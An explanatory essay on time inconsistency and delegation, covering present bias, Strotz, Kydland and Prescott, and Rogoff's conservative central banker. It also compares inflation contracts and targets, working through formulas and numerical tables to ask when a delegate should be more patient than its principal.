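# Time inconsistency and delegation to agents more patient than their principals

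## What is time inconsistency?

A plan is time-inconsistent when it is the best option for a person when they make it but no longer the best for them when the time comes to carry it out, even though they have learned nothing new. For example, a smoker resolves on Sunday to quit on Monday, but on Monday prefers to wait until Tuesday. Similarly, a government announces that it will not protect houses built on a flood plain, then protects them once they are built. Economists have analysed the problem formally since the 1950s, and they often propose giving the decision to someone who weighs the outcomes differently. The best-studied example is the independent central bank, which sets interest rates without instructions from the government. Individuals do something similar when they pay a manager to look after their money, and AI systems that act for their users could in principle play the same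 role.

Should a delegate be more patient than its principal? The principal is the person, government or public to whom the decision belongs, and the delegate is the person, institution or AI system that decides in the principal's place. Patience is the weight a decision-maker gives to later outcomes. Economists express it by discounting later benefits. The discount factor, δ, is the fraction of its value that a benefit keeps for each period of delay. With δ = 0.9, a benefit worth 100 today is worth 90 if it comes one period from now and 81 if it comes in two. With δ = 1, delay makes no difference. A decision-maker acts under commitment if it fixes its policy in advance, and under discretion if it chooses afresh each time.

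### A task that is always worth doing tomorrow

Suppose an hour of exercise costs 6 units of well-being at the time and pays back 8 one period later, the figures that Laibson uses in *Intertemporal Choice Theory* (2014). The person deciding has a present bias, meaning an extra weight on whatever happens now. The standard way to model this is to multiply all future payoffs by a number β below 1, on top of ordinary discounting:

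U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is well-being now, u₁ is well-being next period, and so on. Let β = 0.5 and δ = 1. If the person plans the exercise for tomorrow, the cost and the benefit are both in the future, so β shrinks both and the plan is worth 0.5 × (8 − 6) = 1. When tomorrow comes, the cost is immediate and counts in full while the benefit still counts for half, so exercising is worth 0.5 × 8 − 6 = −2. The person puts it off, and again finds that it would be worth doing the next day.

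A delegate with β = 1 values the exercise at 8 − 6 = 2 and does it, though any β above 0.75 would be enough for this task. This delegate is more patient than the principal is when it is time to exercise, but exactly as patient as the principal was when making the plan the day before, so it adds no values of its own. If the delegate also had a higher δ than the principal, it would take on tasks that the principal never planned to do at any date, which would need a different justification.

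Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced the β-δ model in 1968 to describe how one generation regards the next. *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson 1997) applied it to the successive selves of one person. Today, a person weighs next year against the year after using δ alone. Once next year arrives, they weigh the same two years using β times δ, and the two judgements disagree. A β of 0.5 keeps the arithmetic easy but probably exaggerates the effect. *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (Laibson 2018) reports an experiment on effort that put β at about 0.93. At that value, a person's preference about a task that takes 6 units of effort reverses only if the benefit is worth between 6 and about 6.5 units, whereas at β = 0.5 the range is 6 to 12.

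Even so, small reversals can add up for people who do not foresee them. Laibson's 2014 lecture includes a project whose cost grows by half every period until a deadline. With β = 0.5, next period's cost always seems three quarters as large as today's, so someone who expects to do the project next period keeps postponing it and ends up doing it at the deadline. If the deadline is nine periods away, the final cost is 38 times the original one. Economists call such a person naive, and call someone who foresees the reversals sophisticated. The difference matters for delegation because a naive principal sees no reason to appoint an agent.

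However, people can break plans without being present-biased. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, define consistency in terms of preferences that already allow for circumstances, so a runner who skips training because of a twisted ankle has not reversed her preferences. They also point out that choices can shift towards the present while the underlying preferences stay consistent, for instance because resisting a nearby temptation is itself unpleasant. They prefer the term "present-focused" because calling it "bias" assumes a mistake before anyone has shown one.

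### Strotz and the constant rate

Strotz (1956) gave the first full analysis of plans that their maker will later disobey, in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. In his model, a consumer has a fixed stock to use up over a period and discounts each future date according to its distance from the present. The consumer chooses the best schedule, follows it for a while, and then reconsiders. The remaining dates are now closer, so their weights have changed, and the original schedule is generally no longer the best one for the remaining stock.

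If the discount function depends on delay alone, plans survive re-examination only when the discount rate is constant, as with a plain δ and no β. In Strotz's example, a consumer decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958. At a constant rate, the relative importance of those two years is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so the consumer confirms the plan. Under any other pattern of rates, their relative importance shifts as the dates approach. A discount function that also depends on the calendar date can be consistent without a constant rate. Someone who values champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday can give that date special weight without inconsistency, because the weight does not change as the day approaches. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, prove a more general version in which the discount function may also change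 with the decision-maker's age. Plans then hold if and only if, at every age, the weights on the remaining dates keep the same proportions to one another as they had at the start.

Strotz describes two strategies for a person who foresees that they will not stick to their plan. They can precommit, by closing off later options or attaching a penalty to them, or they can practice consistent planning, which means giving up the ideal plan and choosing the best one they will follow. Strotz treats delegation as a form of precommitment. He calls the firms that manage the finances of actors and other high earners "the logical conclusion" of the wish to bind one's later economic conduct, though he allows that such firms have other and perhaps more important uses. He is most puzzled that people do not precommit more often, and he attributes this to uncertainty. People who do not know what they will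 want or what opportunities will arise have reason to keep their options open.

It is less obvious that the delegate should side with the planner, since that lets yesterday's self overrule today's. Strotz compared the person over time to "an infinity of individuals" whose interests somebody must weigh against each other, and he doubted that the ethical question has an answer. *Who Are I* (He and Zhou 2021), a survey of the later mathematics, likewise finds no uniform standard for ranking naive, committed and sophisticated agents. Strotz did suggest, as a practical rule, that a person is probably as good a judge as anyone of how to divide things between dates that are all at least a couple of years away, and that the choices to worry about are those that bring a benefit now and a loss later. That is a reasonable case for a delegate with β = 1, but it rests on a judgement about which self is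 thinking clearly and does not follow from the model.

### When nobody is impatient

Twenty years later, Kydland and Prescott (1977) described a quite different source of the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. They assumed a government that correctly understands the effects of its actions and has a fixed objective that everyone shares. They showed that choosing the best policy at each moment can still lead to a bad result, because people act beforehand on what they expect the government to do.

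One of their examples is a flood plain, illustrated here with invented numbers. A family gains 2 by building there instead of on higher ground. A flood would do 10 in damage, and a levee that would prevent the damage costs the public 6. Everyone has β = 1 and δ = 1. Once the house stands, the government is right to build the levee, because 6 is less than 10. The family can predict this, so it builds and gains 2, while society loses 4 overall. If the family had believed that no levee would follow, it would have expected a net loss of 8 and stayed on higher ground, and no one would have gained or lost anything. The government would therefore like to promise never to build a levee, but if a family built on the flood plain anyway, the government would do better to break the promise.

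Their other example is the patent. Inventors spend money because they expect a period of monopoly. Once the invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everybody use it, and a government that always acted on this would soon have few inventions to release. In formal terms, the discretionary choice leaves out one effect, that of today's policy on what people did yesterday in anticipation of it. Kydland and Prescott are explicit that the failure is "not due to myopia", since the policymaker takes the whole future into account. (Their vocabulary can mislead here. By a "consistent" policy they mean the discretionary one, which is the inferior of the two.)

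Patience does not solve this problem and can make it worse. Suppose the flood would come one period after the government decides on the levee, and a less patient official, with δ = 0.5, is in charge. This official values the averted damage at only 5 and so declines to spend 6. The family knows this and never builds, which is a better outcome than a more patient official would get. The public needs an official who will predictably refuse, and the reason for refusing hardly matters. However, if the same situation recurs, a policymaker can earn a reputation for keeping promises, and a patient one will value that reputation more. Baddeley (2019), in *Behavioural Macroeconomic Policy*, draws this point from Robert Barro and David Gordon's work on monetary policy.

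The direct remedies change what people can expect, as a law against building on the plain would. Kydland and Prescott suggested that the US Congress legislate simple rules for monetary and fiscal policy that take effect only after two years, which would leave almost no room for discretion. A rule can also vary with circumstances. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* separates rules such as "no flood relief, period" from rules that set out in advance a different response to each situation. The other remedy is to delegate the decision. Nagel (2026), in *Central bank independence*, traces a line from Kydland and Prescott to Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 proposal to hand monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. That proposal relies on the banker having different aims from the public, and the banker need not be any more patient.

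### Which principals need a patient delegate

Present bias and the expectations trap both lead to broken plans, but Baddeley describes the first as a conflict within one person and the second as a conflict between people. They call for different kinds of commitment. Ericson and Laibson contrast a smoker who flushes cigarettes down the toilet with a general who burns the bridge behind an army. The smoker's act works even if no one else learns of it, while the general's works because the enemy can see that retreat is impossible. Similarly, a present-biased principal can appoint a patient delegate in private, but a government caught in the expectations trap gains nothing from a delegate unless the public knows about the appointment and believes it will last. The two problems can also occur together, as in Baddeley's model, where a policymaker's present bias narrows the range of inflation targets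 the public will find credible.

A principal can also be impatient without being time-inconsistent. Suppose someone with no present bias and δ = 0.7 faces the same hour of exercise. Doing it now is worth 0.7 × 8 − 6 = −0.4, and planning it for tomorrow is worth 0.7 × (0.7 × 8 − 6), or about −0.3. This person does not exercise, does not intend to, and will not regret it on their own terms. Their plans are consistent because Strotz's condition requires only that the discount rate be constant, however high it is. A delegate with δ = 1 would make them exercise anyway, against both their present wishes and their earlier plans.

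A steadily impatient principal has no inconsistency for delegation to cure. Someone could still defend a patient delegate because the decision affects other people, such as later generations, or because they think the principal's values are wrong, but those arguments are about whose interests count and who may decide, and the economics of self-control gives them no support. Asking for a binding choice about a date well in the future helps to tell the two kinds of principal apart, since the present-biased person signs up for the exercise and the steadily impatient one declines. Governments are harder to test because the officials who make the plan are often not the ones who will carry it out.

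### Patience is not the same as a long horizon

Patience is also easy to confuse with the planning horizon, which is how far ahead a decision-maker optimises its choices. Patience is a matter of values, whereas a horizon may reflect only limited computing power or a design decision, as when a chess program searches a fixed number of moves ahead. Both are separate from how long a task an AI system can complete, which is a matter of ability. Lattimore and Hutter write a horizon as a discount function that drops to zero after a certain point, but it behaves quite differently from ordinary impatience.

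In their example, an agent can collect a single reward at any step, and the reward grows the longer it waits: 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on towards 1. An agent that gives full weight to the current step and the next, and ignores all later steps, always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects the reward. An agent that discounts at a constant rate eventually collects it. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9 per step, it takes the 3/4 at the third step.

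The two-step agent never collects the reward because its window moves forward along with it. It doesn't lack patience, since it values the next step as highly as the current one. A longer window wouldn't help, because an agent with a window of 100 steps would always plan to collect the reward 99 steps later and never collect it. An agent that could see only the current step would do better than either, because it would take the 1/2 at once. If the horizon were a fixed date instead, the agent would wait until the last step before that date, take the reward, and never have reason to revise its plan.

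## Why appoint a delegate who disagrees with you?

After their examples of the flood plain and the patent, Kydland and Prescott turned to inflation. Firms and workers agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, firms hire more people, and output rises for a while. A government that wants more output therefore has a reason to create slightly more inflation than people expect. But people know this, so they expect more inflation from the start.

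### Inflation without the extra output

In the textbook version of the problem, close to the one in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Time Inconsistency and the Inflation Bias* (2014), society wants to keep the following loss as small as possible:

L = ½[π² + λ(x − k)²]

Here π is inflation, measured from its ideal rate, and x is output relative to its natural level, which is where output settles when inflation matches expectations. Society would like output to be higher than that by an amount k, and λ is the weight it puts on output relative to inflation. Actual output depends on surprise inflation and on luck:

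x = π − πᵉ − ε

The term πᵉ is expected inflation, and ε is a supply shock, such as a jump in the price of oil, which lowers output when positive. The shock averages zero, has variance σ², and arrives after people have agreed on wages but before the policymaker acts.

In *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, Barro and Gordon (1981) explain that society wants output above its natural level because income taxes and unemployment benefits lead people to work less than would be efficient, so everybody gains if employment rises a little. Their policymaker has the same preferences as the public and makes no mistakes.

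Under discretion, the policymaker takes πᵉ as given and raises inflation until a little more of it would cost as much as the extra output is worth. The marginal cost is π and the marginal gain is λ(k − x). Setting the two equal and substituting for x gives

π = λ(πᵉ + ε + k)/(1 + λ)

Let λ = k = 1 and suppose there is no shock. If people expect zero inflation, the policymaker chooses 0.5, so zero was the wrong thing to expect. If they expect 0.5, the policymaker chooses 0.75, and if they expect 0.75, the choice is 0.875. Only at an expected rate of 1 does the policymaker do what people expected. In general, the expectation that turns out right on average is πᵉ = λk, and the outcomes are

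π = λk + λε/(1 + λ)

x = −ε/(1 + λ)

Average inflation is λk, which economists call the inflation bias, while average output is at its natural level. The bias harms society every year and brings no benefit, because the surprise that was supposed to raise output never happens on average. If the policymaker could commit in advance, it would eliminate the bias and keep the response to shocks, and everyone would be better off. But a bare promise of zero inflation would fail for the same reason as a promise never to build a levee.

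Barro and Gordon offered this as an explanation of what governments were doing. Inflation was high, and the authorities kept expanding the money supply when unemployment rose, even though some evidence suggested that anticipated expansions had no effect on employment. In their model, the policymaker behaves this way even though everyone is rational. The model also implies that inflation rises with the natural rate of unemployment, which they thought fitted the United States in the 1970s.

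### Giving the decision to someone with a different λ

Rogoff (1985) worked out how much more a central banker should dislike inflation than society does, in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*. In the notation above, such a "conservative" central banker puts a lower weight on output (λ′) than society does (λ).

The banker has full discretion and faces the same temptation as before, only weaker. Average inflation is now λ′k. After a shock, inflation moves by λ′ε/(1 + λ′) and output by −ε/(1 + λ′). Society still judges the results by its own λ, so its expected loss is

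½[λ′²k² + λk² + σ²(λ′² + λ)/(1 + λ′)²]

The term λ′²k² is the loss from average inflation, and it shrinks as the banker becomes more conservative. The term λk² is the loss from never reaching the output goal, which no banker can change. The last term, the loss from shocks, is smallest when λ′ = λ, because a banker with society's weights divides the damage between inflation and output as society would.

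To find the best banker, differentiate the expected loss with respect to λ′ and set the result to zero:

λ′k² = σ²(λ − λ′)/(1 + λ′)³

As λ′ goes from 0 to λ, the left side rises steadily from zero to a positive value, while the right side falls from a positive value to zero. They are therefore equal at exactly one λ′, strictly between 0 and λ. Rogoff writes that the ideal banker puts a "large, but finite" weight on inflation.

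The table shows the results for λ = k = σ² = 1. Under commitment, society binds itself to zero average inflation and to its own preferred response to shocks.

| Who decides | Average inflation | Loss from average inflation | Loss from missing the output goal | Loss from shocks | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A policymaker with society's weights (λ′ = 1) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
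| The best delegate (λ′ ≈ 0.31) | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| A delegate who cares only about inflation (λ′ = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Society under full commitment | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The best delegate puts less than a third as much weight on output as society does and achieves about three quarters of what full commitment would. A delegate who cares only about inflation does better than no delegate here but worse than the moderate one.

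### Why some disagreement helps and too much hurts

Suppose society replaces a banker who shares its weight of 1 with one whose weight is 0.9. The loss from average inflation falls from 0.50 to 0.405. The loss from shocks rises by less than 0.001, because society's own response to shocks was already the best one and a small change from the best choice adds almost no loss. This is the envelope theorem, which Rogoff used in the original proof. Lowering the weight from 0.1 to zero, however, reduces the loss from average inflation by only 0.005 and raises the loss from shocks by about 0.083.

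The right amount of disagreement therefore depends on society's output goal and the size of shocks. If society had no over-ambitious output goal (k = 0), there would be no inflation bias and the best delegate would share society's weights. If there were no shocks (σ² = 0), the best delegate would care only about inflation. But such a delegate is worse than none once σ² exceeds (1 + λ)k². For example, if σ² is 4 and everything else stays the same, the loss is 2.5 with a delegate who cares only about inflation and 2.0 without a delegate. The best weight rises to about 0.53 and gives a loss of 1.73.

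In *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, a paper presented in 1986, Rogoff describes a country that needs to default on part of its debt to pay for war preparations. Surprise inflation would do this quietly by reducing the debt's real value, but a central banker who cares only about inflation would refuse to create it. In the paper's account of ordinary times, once wages are fixed, the US Congress sincerely wishes that the banker would inflate more and complains that interest rates are too high. It still reappoints the banker, because expected inflation would be higher next year under anyone else. The principal's complaints therefore do not show that the appointment was a mistake, although a principal would also complain about a badly chosen delegate.

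In *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, Rogoff (2021) called the conservative banker "one illustrative example" of a more general trade-off between credibility and flexibility. Most of his 1985 paper was about which rule or target a central bank should follow, and how strictly. It gave Milton Friedman's proposal to write a fixed rate of money growth into the US constitution as an example of a rule that was too strict, because Friedman did not foresee how changes in payment systems would destabilise the demand for money.

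### Can the public rely on the disagreement?

A conservative banker lowers expected inflation only if people know how the banker will behave. Matthew Canzoneri objected that the public can never be certain of a central banker's preferences. Rogoff replied that certainty may not be needed if society can tell groups of candidates apart, for instance by their careers, past statements and whether their friends are bankers. His reply seems right within the model, where wages depend on the inflation people expect on average, so an appointment that makes a low λ′ more likely already helps somewhat.

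A more basic objection is that the government could overrule the banker, which would make the bank a "mere veil". The 1985 paper was hard to publish partly because referees made this point. Rogoff answers that hearings and debates slow legislatures down, and that even a delegate whom Congress can eventually remove is useful if surprise inflation works only in the short run. He admits that this argument needs a theory of why legislatures are slow, and suggests that it is partly because inflation helps debtors and hurts creditors, so somebody always has a reason to hold up a change.

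### Disagreeing about the goal instead

Appointing a conservative banker reduces the inflation bias indirectly, by changing the weight λ rather than the output goal k that causes the bias. The change in λ also distorts the response to shocks. A delegate who kept society's λ but ignored the output goal would do better. Setting k = 0 in the policymaker's choice gives zero average inflation and the same response to shocks as under commitment. In the worked example, society's loss would be 0.75, the lowest possible.

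Several economists, including Bennett McCallum, Alan Blinder and Charles Bean, thought that real central banks might already aim for the natural level of output. Mash (2000), in *The Time Inconsistency of Monetary Policy with Inflation Persistence*, summarises their view that an institution free of most political pressure will tend to do this, which leaves no bias for a conservative banker to correct. But if the bank still wants some output above that level, part of the bias remains.

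This delegate also disagrees with society, but only about the wish for more output. That wish causes the problem, even though society would benefit from more output. Society can also try to get the same result from a banker with ordinary preferences by penalizing inflation or setting a target. Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, `Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, combines a target with a conservative banker. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, find that conservatism can still be worth having when contracts and targets are available.

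### Conservatism is not patience

Rogoff's banker has different priorities from society, not a lower discount rate. The derivation above has no discount factor because the benefit and harm of inflation fall in the same period. A banker with the right λ′ would therefore do the job even if they cared nothing for next year, while a banker who shared society's λ would produce the full inflation bias even with δ = 1.

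People easily confuse disliking inflation with being patient because, in practice, surprise inflation often brings its benefits early and its costs late, so a banker who refuses it looks far-sighted. Mash's paper opens with a remark by Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve, that a long time horizon is "perhaps the principal raison d'etre for central bank independence". But you can't tell from a high interest rate whether the person who set it dislikes inflation or cares about the distant future. The difference matters when using central banks as evidence for patient delegates in general, and the basic version of Rogoff's argument provides no such evidence.

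Patience does matter in two extensions of the model, one of which concerns reputation. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983), a policymaker announces an inflation rate π*, and people believe it if the policymaker kept to the announcement in the last period. After a surprise, they expect the discretionary rate for one period and then trust the policymaker again. The policymaker's loss in each period is (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ), where a measures the harm from inflation and b the benefit from surprise inflation. Under pure discretion, the policymaker chooses b/a whatever its discount factor.

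With reputation at stake, the policymaker compares a gain now with a loss next period. Breaking the promise gains (a/2)(b/a − π*)² at once. The loss of trust costs (a/2)[(b/a)² − π*²] one period later, which the policymaker multiplies by δ. The lowest inflation rate that people can believe is the one at which these are equal:

π* = (b/a)(1 − δ)/(1 + δ)

Suppose that inflation under discretion is 10%. A policymaker with δ = 0.5 can credibly promise inflation of about 3.3%, and one with δ = 0.9 can promise about 0.5%. No policymaker with δ below 1 can credibly promise zero. Rogoff concluded in a 1986 paper that where reputation matters, it could help to appoint a banker with an "exceptionally low discount rate", which is different from appointing a conservative one. He suggested long terms of office as one way to achieve this. In practice, long terms would lengthen the banker's planning horizon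 without changing how much the banker cares about later years.

However, the formula also implies that appointing a more patient banker helps little if the policymaker is already fairly patient. If a period is a year and the policymaker discounts at an ordinary 3% or so, δ is about 0.97 and the credible rate is already about 0.15%, so a more patient banker could lower it by only a fraction of a percentage point. The large gains come from replacing someone very impatient, such as a government facing an election. The result is also fragile, because it depends on how people react to a broken promise. Barro and Gordon chose one period of distrust for their example, and they acknowledge that other lengths give other outcomes and that they have no satisfactory way to choose between them.

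### A banker who is more patient than society

The other extension, Mash's, comes closer to a real argument for a delegate who is more patient than the principal. It assumes that some of this year's inflation carries over into next year whatever people expect. A burst of inflation then raises output now and does part of its harm later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the extra output is worth 5 and that the inflation does harm worth 3 this year and 3 next year. A banker with δ = 0.5 counts the total harm as 4.5 and goes ahead, while one with δ = 0.9 counts it as 5.7 and refuses. Wage-setters who know that the more patient banker will refuse expect less inflation.

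In Mash's model, a banker whose discount rate is lower than society's true rate reduces the inflation bias and also improves the response to shocks. A conservative banker worsens the response to shocks in the standard model, though a mildly conservative one improves it when inflation persists. Extra patience helps so much that, unless inflation is almost fully persistent, the ideal banker would value the future more than the present. Mash thinks such a banker is unlikely to exist and rules out that option, so the best remaining choice is a banker who weighs all years equally.

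Society gains from a delegate with a higher δ even if its own δ is right and it is not present-biased, because the delegate's extra patience partly makes up for the missing commitment. Rogoff's lower λ′ works the same way. The gain also depends on the same expectations trap and disappears without it. If inflation persists completely, expectations no longer affect the outcome, so there is no time inconsistency to correct. The gain also disappears if inflation does not persist at all, because δ is then irrelevant.

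Mash adds that political pressures may make a government less patient than the society it represents. In that case, some of the benefit from a patient banker comes from restoring society's own δ, and the rest comes from exceeding it. Comparing an independent central bank with an elected government shows only the combined effect.

### What a present-biased principal should want

Delegation can fully correct a principal's present bias, because a delegate with β = 1 and the same δ does what the principal planned. This delegate is more like the banker who ignores the output goal than like the conservative one.

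The loss from appointing a delegate more patient than the principal's plan requires is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose tasks arrive one at a time. Each yields 1 unit of well-being after some delay and requires effort now, which is equally likely to be worth any amount between 0 and 1. The principal has β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. When the delay is one period, the principal plans to do every task that requires effort below 0.9, but in the moment does only those below 0.45. Judged by the plan, the average loss per task is half the square of the gap between the two cut-offs, or about 0.10. A delegate with β = 1 and δ = 0.9 follows the plan exactly, so there is no loss. If the delegate instead has β = 1 and δ = 1, they do every task, including the few that require effort above 0.9, and the average loss is only 0.005.

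On short delays, too much patience does little harm and is far better than no delegate. With a delay of ten periods, an overly patient delegate is worse than none. A benefit of 1 is then worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, to the planner, so the planned cut-off is 0.35. Left alone, the principal stops at about 0.17 and loses about 0.015 per task. The delegate with δ = 1 still does every task and loses about 0.21 per task, roughly fourteen times as much. A small difference in δ compounds with every period of delay, so a delegate who seems only slightly too patient over short delays can be badly wrong over long ones.

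In Rogoff's model, a delegate with the principal's own preferences leaves the inflation bias in place, so a small disagreement brings a real gain with almost no loss. Here, a delegate with β = 1 and the principal's δ already carries out the plan perfectly, so any further patience only makes the outcome worse. A more patient delegate would be useful only if there were another problem, such as an expectations trap like Mash's.

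The delegate may also have some present bias. Suppose the best one available has β = 0.9. For tasks with a one-period delay, raising this delegate's δ from 0.9 to 1 restores the planned cut-off of 0.9. But for tasks with a ten-period delay, the same change raises the cut-off from about 0.31 to 0.9, much further from the planned 0.35.

Something similar happens if the principal and delegate have equal say and use the average of the cut-offs they each prefer. If the principal has β = 0.93, the figure from Laibson's effort experiment, and δ = 0.9, the delegate would need a δ of about 0.96 to bring the average up to the planned cut-off for tasks with a one-period delay, but only about 0.91 for tasks with a ten-period delay.

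## Should you choose the delegate's preferences or its incentives?

Rogoff's conservative banker lowers inflation by having different priorities from the public. The alternative is to appoint someone who shares the public's priorities and reward them for keeping inflation low. Walsh's *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (1995) showed that a contract tying the banker's reward to inflation can remove the inflation bias while still leaving the banker to respond to shocks as society would wish. Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini made a similar argument in 1993.

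### A fee on inflation

Suppose the banker weighs inflation and output as society does, but also pays a fee of t for each point of inflation and receives the same amount for each point of deflation. The banker then minimises

½[π² + λ(x − k)²] + tπ

An extra point of inflation now costs the banker π + t instead of π, while the gain is still λ(k − x). Setting the two equal and substituting for x gives

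π = [λ(πᵉ + ε + k) − t]/(1 + λ)

If expectations are right on average, expected inflation is πᵉ = λk − t, so a fee of t = λk brings average inflation down to zero, and the banker pays nothing on average. The response to shocks is the same as under full commitment. With λ = k = σ² = 1, the fee is 1 and society's loss is 0.75, compared with 0.87 for the best conservative banker and 1.25 without a delegate.

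The fee does better than conservatism because it is the same size as the mistake it corrects. A policymaker who takes expectations as given understates the loss from each extra point of inflation by λk, whatever the shock, and the fee adds that amount back. After a shock of 1, a banker who pays the fee lets inflation rise by 0.5 and output fall by 0.5. The best conservative banker lets inflation rise only 0.24 above its average, and output falls by 0.76.

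However, the right fee depends on the banker's preferences. Walsh (1995), in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, stresses that a simple contract based on inflation works only if the banker shares society's preferences. Suppose the government appoints a banker who cares only about inflation and also charges that banker a fee of 1. The banker produces inflation of −1 every year, and society's loss is 1.5, which is worse than having no delegate.

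The banker also has to be willing to accept the contract. Candel-Sánchez and Campoy-Miñarro argued that a government that cares about the cost of the contract would charge only two thirds of Walsh's fee and leave a third of the bias in place. Chortareas and Miller (2006), in *The Walsh Contracts for Central Bankers Are Optimal After All!*, reply that this result assumes the government can force the contract on the banker, and that if the banker can refuse it, the full fee is best again. They add that someone who accepts a bad contract for the prestige of the job has no reason to follow its terms.

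### A target the banker is expected to miss

Svensson gets the same result with an inflation target set λk below the ideal rate. The banker then minds the distance from −λk instead of the distance from zero. Since

½(π + λk)² = ½π² + λkπ + a constant

the target affects the banker's choices exactly as a fee of λk would, and the loss is again 0.75.

Average inflation is always above the target. If the ideal rate is 2% and the inflation bias is 1 point, the government should set a target of 1% and expect 2%. Svensson accepts that such a target may not be fully credible, but considers targets much easier to implement than contracts. A government can announce a target without working out how to pay a central banker, but the target works only if the banker minds missing it. Chortareas and Miller complain that the research on targets doesn't explain how to penalize the banker without a contract.

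### When the banker's preferences are uncertain

So far, we have assumed that the government knows the banker's preferences. Muscatelli (1998), in *Inflation Contracts and Inflation Targets Under Uncertainty*, assumes instead that the banker's weights on inflation and output differ from society's by an unknown amount. For example, society puts a weight of 1 on each, while the banker is equally likely to put 1.5 on output and 0.5 on inflation or the reverse.

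If there is no shock and people expect zero inflation, a target of −1 leads the first banker to choose inflation of 0.5 and the second to choose −0.5. With a fee of 1, they choose 0.25 and −0.25. Both bankers pay the fee at the same rate, but a target has the least effect on a banker who cares little about inflation, even though that banker needs it most.

The table uses Muscatelli's model with the same numbers as before. When the weights are uncertain, the best fee is about 1.11.

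| Arrangement | Loss if the banker shares society's weights | Loss if the banker's weights are uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| No delegate | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Inflation target | 0.75 | 1.06 |
| Fee on inflation | 0.75 | 0.87 |

Beetsma and Jensen (1998) likewise found that contracts beat targets when preferences are uncertain. So did Schaling, Hoeberichts and Eijffinger (1998) in *Incentive schemes for central bankers under uncertainty*, although in their model uncertainty raises expected inflation, because a shift in the banker's preferences towards output adds more inflation than an equal shift the other way removes. For example, inflation is 0.50% without a shift, 0.67% after a shift towards output and 0.40% after the opposite one. In Beetsma and Jensen's model, the best fee depends on how uncertain the government is, but the best target does not. Schaling and colleagues find the reverse.

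Uncertainty also revives the case for a conservative banker. The loss under the fee is 0.87, about the same as under Rogoff's best banker when everyone knows that banker's preferences exactly. A government that is good at judging candidates could therefore do about as well by choosing the right person as by paying the fee to someone whose preferences are uncertain. It can also combine the two. Muscatelli finds, as do Schaling and colleagues, that a somewhat conservative banker improves on a contract alone, because a higher weight on inflation dampens the effects of the unknown part of the banker's preferences.

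Herrendorf and Lockwood reach a similar conclusion for another reason. If wage-setters learn something about a coming shock before they agree wages, the inflation bias varies from year to year. A fixed fee cannot vary with it, so a conservative banker helps unless the government can adjust the contract to every circumstance.

With enough uncertainty, it may be better not to delegate at all. In the example, the variance of the banker's weights is 0.25, and a target becomes worse than no delegate once that variance exceeds 0.4. A fee is more robust. When the variance of the weights is 0.25, a fee is worse than no delegate only if the variance of the shocks is above about 7 instead of 1.

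### Paying for patience

A present-biased principal has the same choice between preferences and incentives. A delegate who shares the principal's β of 0.5 and has δ = 1 will put off the hour of exercise, which has a cost of 6 now and a benefit of 8 next period. If the delegate also receives a bonus of 8 when the benefit arrives, exercising is worth 0.5 × (8 + 8) − 6 = 2, the same as it is worth to a delegate with β = 1 and no bonus. In general, the bonus should be (1/β − 1) times the benefit, whatever the delay, because δ discounts both equally.

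In theory, a contract can correct present bias as well as Walsh's fee corrects inflation bias. But someone has to measure the benefit when it arrives, and the delegate has to expect to be around to collect the bonus. Both conditions are realistic for exercise but not for a decision whose results are fifty years away. The principal also has to know the delegate's β. If β is 0.93, a bonus designed for 0.5 makes the delegate value later benefits at 1.86 times their worth and accept a cost of 14 for a benefit of 8. A delegate who already has β = 1 needs no bonus, so the case for choosing a delegate by its preferences grows stronger as the outcomes become more distant.

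### When the mistake can run in either direction

In *Optimal Contracts and Inflation Targets Revisited*, Persson and Tabellini (2024) reconsider Walsh's contract after a long period when many central banks had interest rates close to zero and could hardly cut them further. When rates are this low in a slump, higher expected inflation helps by lowering the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation.

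Because people base their expectations partly on what the central bank does in normal times, the best policy allows somewhat more inflation then than would otherwise be ideal. A bank with discretion ignores its effect on expectations, because they are already fixed when it acts. Its pursuit of output pushes inflation too high, while its neglect of the next slump pushes inflation too low. The right contract charges the bank a fee for inflation if the first effect is larger and pays it a subsidy if the second is. The contract applies only when interest rates are above zero, since at zero the bank cannot control inflation.

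In one of Persson and Tabellini's illustrations, the ideal inflation rate is 2%, and the real interest rate that would keep the economy in balance falls to −3% a quarter of the time. The best target for normal times is then about 2.5%. The two mistakes cancel out if the ordinary inflation bias is about 0.6 percentage points. The government should penalise inflation if the bias is larger and reward inflation if the bias is smaller.

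The ideal contract also depends on the natural level of output, which no one can verify. Without that information, the best contract includes a penalty that rises with the square of inflation's distance from the target. This penalty distorts the response to shocks, much as a conservative banker does, and Schaling and colleagues point out that the two are mathematically equivalent. The choice between preferences and incentives then makes no difference within the model, but it still matters in practice because only the penalty needs someone to enforce it.

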